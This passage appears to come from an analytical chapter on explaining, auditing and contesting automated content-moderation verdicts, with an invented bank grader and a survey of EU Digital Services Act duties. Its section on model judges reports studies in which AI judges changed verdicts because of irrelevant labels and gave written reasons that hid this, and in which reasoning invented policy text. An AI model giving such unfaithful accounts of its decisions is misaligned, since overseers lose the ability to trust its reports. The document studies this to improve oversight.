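| Attribute | To the rule that matched | To the model as a whole | To the model, or to one proposition if the prompt asks about each | Only if the software saved every component's result |
| Explain | Completely, for its own verdict | By a score, perhaps with highlighted words | By a written reason, which may be wrong | By a mixture of these |
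| Contest | By showing that the match was innocent | By disputing the outcome | By disputing how it read the policy | By disputing any proposition the owner discloses |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks words, and setting it to zero makes the model's answers more repeatable. Hosted models don't always offer this setting. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) ran five frontier models without control over temperature.

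### What a matched rule explains

If the bank's text check finds no risk notice in a reply, the explanation is short and complete: the code searched for a certain sentence, and the sentence was not there. Anyone can confirm this by hand. But it leaves open whether the code was searching for the right thing. A log of the Reddit rule that matched "IT" would have explained every one of its mistakes perfectly. (A formal proof about policy code has the same limit, and in a points system even the individual weights can mislead.)

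A trained classifier cannot cite the clause it applied because it is never given the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. Some techniques are designed to extract the passages that most influenced its score. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that legal experts disagreed with the passages such techniques picked out for a classifier of human-rights cases. The techniques may still have correctly identified what the classifier relied on, in which case it relied on passages that a lawyer would not.

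### Whether to believe a model's written reason

A model adjudicator can write its reason in plain English. OpenAI presents this as an advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard, since developers can read the model's reasoning to understand its decisions. But in the technical report released the same day, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including policy language that is not in the developer's policy.

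The bank can catch some of this by requiring the model to quote the clause it relied on and using code to check that the quotation appears in the policy. But the model may still quote a real clause that had no effect on its verdict.

Researchers test for that by changing something that should not matter, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the reason mentions the change. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and give a brief reason. They put invented labels on the answers, such as the date 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The table gives the results for five of the models. "Shift" is how many percentage points more often a model chose an answer when it carried the newer date.

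| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Reasons that mention the date | Stories: shift | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. One could defend preferring a more recent answer to a factual question, though hardly a more recent story, but the stated reason should then mention the date. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an experiment with similar labels, the models instead attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

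These are older models, and 100 pairs give only rough figures. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found the same tendency in judges of summaries and reduced it by making the judges reason in a fixed structure, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper gives no confidence intervals. None of these experiments involved a content policy, but models' explanations of policy verdicts probably have the same problem, so the bank should treat a written reason as a hypothesis about what produced the verdict.

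The bank can test the model's explanation for a verdict. If the model labels a reply as being about investments "because it recommends an index fund", the bank can delete the recommendation and run the model again several times. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on the recommendation, or at least not on that alone. The bank can also change details that should not matter, such as the customer's name, and check whether the verdict changes.

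A wrong reason can also mislead whoever reviews the verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) showed 14 models wrong answers with and without a plausible explanation. With a plain explanation, the models rejected the wrong answers 12.7 points less often on average, and deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often. The study tested models rather than people, but hiding the first grader's reason until the reviewer has reached a verdict is an easy precaution whether the reviewer is a model or a person.

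### A record of one blocked reply

Since the bank can't count on the model to explain itself later, it has to save what happened at the time. Suppose a customer asks whether an index fund is a good place for savings. The assistant explains what an index fund is and adds the bank's risk notice: "Investments can fall in value, so you may get back less than you’ve put in." The grader blocks the reply under clause (b). An invented record might look like this:

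| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The customer's question and the assistant's reply, character for character |
| Policy | Version 7 |
| C, card number | No (card check, version 5) |
| I, about investments | Yes (model, probability 0.91) |
| N, risk notice | No (text check, version 3) |
| T, threatening language | No (model, probability 0.01) |
| Q, quotation to report a threat | No (model, probability 0.01) |
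| Model and prompt | Dated model version, its settings, prompt version 12, and the raw output |
| Threshold | 0.50 for I, T and Q |
| Combining rule | C or (I and not N) or (T and not Q), version 2 |
| Verdict | Violation of clause (b); reply blocked |
| Human reversal | Next day: notice present, reply restored |

The record attributes the verdict to two propositions, I and N. An auditor can now change one component at a time and leave the rest alone:

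| Change | I | N | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Violation |
| Raise the threshold to 0.80 | Yes | No | Violation |
| Use a newer model (probability 0.84) | Yes | No | Violation |
| Use version 4 of the text check, which ignores the style of apostrophes | Yes | Yes | Compliant |

The error was in the text check. The assistant had typed a curly apostrophe in "you’ve", and version 3 accepted only a straight one. The model had judged correctly, but a record with only the final verdict would not have shown this.

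Testing the new threshold of 0.80 requires the saved probability, because a bare "yes" would not show whether the result changes. Testing the new text check requires the reply exactly as the assistant wrote it, since a normalised copy might already have straightened the apostrophe. Both tests give exact results without another model call, but testing the newer model requires a new one.

The auditor should then run version 4 on every reply that version 3 blocked under clause (b), since most customers whose replies were blocked because of an apostrophe will not have complained.

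In a cascade, some components don't run on every item. When a component is skipped, the record should give its result as "not run" instead of "no". Records of card-number violations also need care because they contain the card number. Masking the digits protects the customer but prevents anyone from repeating the Luhn check. The bank could keep the original encrypted, restrict who can open it, and delete it when the appeal period ends.

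### When one true reason is not enough

A person who wants to contest a verdict, or fix the problem and try again, needs an explanation that is complete as well as correct. Arunkumar V gives the example of a family that applies for American public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact alone bars it from admission. A language model given the rules and the application correctly explains that the assets are too high, but doesn't mention the home. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again, this time because of the home.

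The explanation lacks what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity, because no change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. The same problem can arise with the bank's formula. If a reply contains a card number and also discusses investments without the notice, removing the number still leaves a violation. An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent ground for the refusal.

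Arunkumar V tested this on seven sets of rules, covering software access, welfare and student aid. In six of them, when several reasons applied, a single correct reason almost never gave recourse. Twenty language models then wrote explanations. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one real reason in full, 37% would have left the person denied. When several reasons applied, explanations from frontier models gave recourse in 92–99% of cases, compared with 23% for the weakest open model. These figures are generous because they count an explanation as valid if some change to the cited facts would work, whether or not the explanation states that change.

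The usual quality check, in which a language model judges whether the stated reasons are correct, would have missed the problem because the model approved nearly all the explanations. A strong model did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

A hybrid grader with a full record can avoid the problem, because code can list every clause that the formula marks as broken. To do this, the grader must evaluate every clause. Stopping at the first violation takes less computation, but then the grader can give the customer only one reason at a time.

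### What the Digital Services Act requires

For many online services in the European Union, some of this is compulsory. The Digital Services Act, in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), sets these duties among others:

| Duty | Article | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules in plain language, with information on the tools used for moderation, including algorithms | 14 | All intermediary services |
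| Give affected users specific reasons: the facts relied on, the rule, any use of automation, and how to appeal | 17 | Services that store users' content |
| Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone | 20 | Online platforms |
| Cooperate with certified outside bodies that settle disputes, though their decisions are not binding | 21 | Online platforms |
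| Report every year on complaints, reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | 15 | All intermediary services |
| Send each decision and its reasons to a public database, without personal data | 24 | Online platforms |

The Digital Services Act exempts small firms from most of the duties on platforms and from the yearly report. According to EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's law database, the Act is still in force, and a correction of March 2026 does not affect the English version. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package from November 2025, amends several digital laws on data protection, cookies, data sharing and AI. The list in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) does not include the Digital Services Act.

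The duty to give reasons applies to content that users provide, so it probably doesn't cover a reply that the bank's assistant wrote. The duty requires a platform with a hybrid grader to tell users whether it used automated means to find the content and whether it used them in the decision. The platform can't do this if its software saved only "removed".

The largest services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have extra duties and face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company.

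### What the published error rates measure

The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed about 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users had appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law.

A 30% reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't show what share of all moderation decisions are wrong. Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, receive 10,000 appeals and correctly reverse 3,000 of the removals, which gives both a reversal rate of 30%. On the first platform, everyone whose post was wrongly removed appealed, so there were 3,000 wrongful removals and its precision is 97%. On the second, only one in ten of them appealed, so there were 30,000 wrongful removals and its precision is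 70%.

Outside appeals involve an even more selective set of cases. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that the certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Some of the overturned decisions may have been false negatives, since one of the bodies also takes disputes about harmful posts that a platform left up, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

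Changes in removals and appeals over time give some evidence of errors. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a single quarter of late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so some of the extra removals were probably wrong. Nobody outside Meta can tell how many, because Meta does not publish an estimate of precision. When independent experts asked for one in 2019, Meta replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, though it already used them internally.

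The Act does require "indicators of the accuracy" of automated tools, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that it leaves both the measure and the correct answers undefined. The invented model adjudicator from the first section shows how much room that leaves. On a stream of 100,000 items with 1,000 violations, a platform could truthfully publish any of these as its error rate:

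| What the platform counts | "Error rate" |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, out of all verdicts | 2.1% |
| Clean items blocked, out of all clean items | 2.0% |
| Violations missed, out of all violations | 10% |
| Wrongful blocks, out of all blocks | 69% |
| Blocks reversed, out of all blocks, if one wrongly blocked user in ten appeals and wins | 7% |

A platform that wanted to look good would not choose the fourth. Davy thinks the accuracy information that platforms have published so far is essentially meaningless.

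Comparisons should at least become easier. In December 2025 Verfassungsblog (2025) was still calling for common methods, periods and categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribes templates and requires the largest services to report every six months and all services to keep their reports public for five years. The first reports on the new templates were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Even with a common template, services still need fresh human labels to measure precision and recall, although they can count reversals with a database query.

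### Whether published rules help evaders

Platforms have a serious objection to disclosing more, which is that people who want to break the rules will also read the disclosures. SpamAssassin lowered a message's spam score when it found signs of legitimate mail, so spammers forged those signs. An explanation that gives honest users recourse by telling them what to change to get a different verdict also gives evaders that information.

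The objection is much stronger for disclosures that reveal how a grader detects violations than for explanations in the policy's terms. Someone who intends to go on threatening people learns little from "Your post threatens someone", but can learn which words to replace from "Your post matched the phrase 'hurt your family'". A platform can therefore publish its policy and explain verdicts in the policy's terms, while keeping its phrase lists and thresholds private. The Act seems to allow this, since it requires information about the tools and the facts behind a decision but does not explicitly call for patterns or cut-offs. It also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons, so a platform need not explain each deletion to a spammer.

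Keeping a grader's rules secret protects it less than it seems to, since spammers and models in training can both find its weaknesses without seeing its code. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to appeal. Someone whose post about a "skill" was removed because the word contains "kill" can't point out the mistake without knowing which letters matched. If the platform won't tell the user, it should at least show the match to the person who reviews the appeal.
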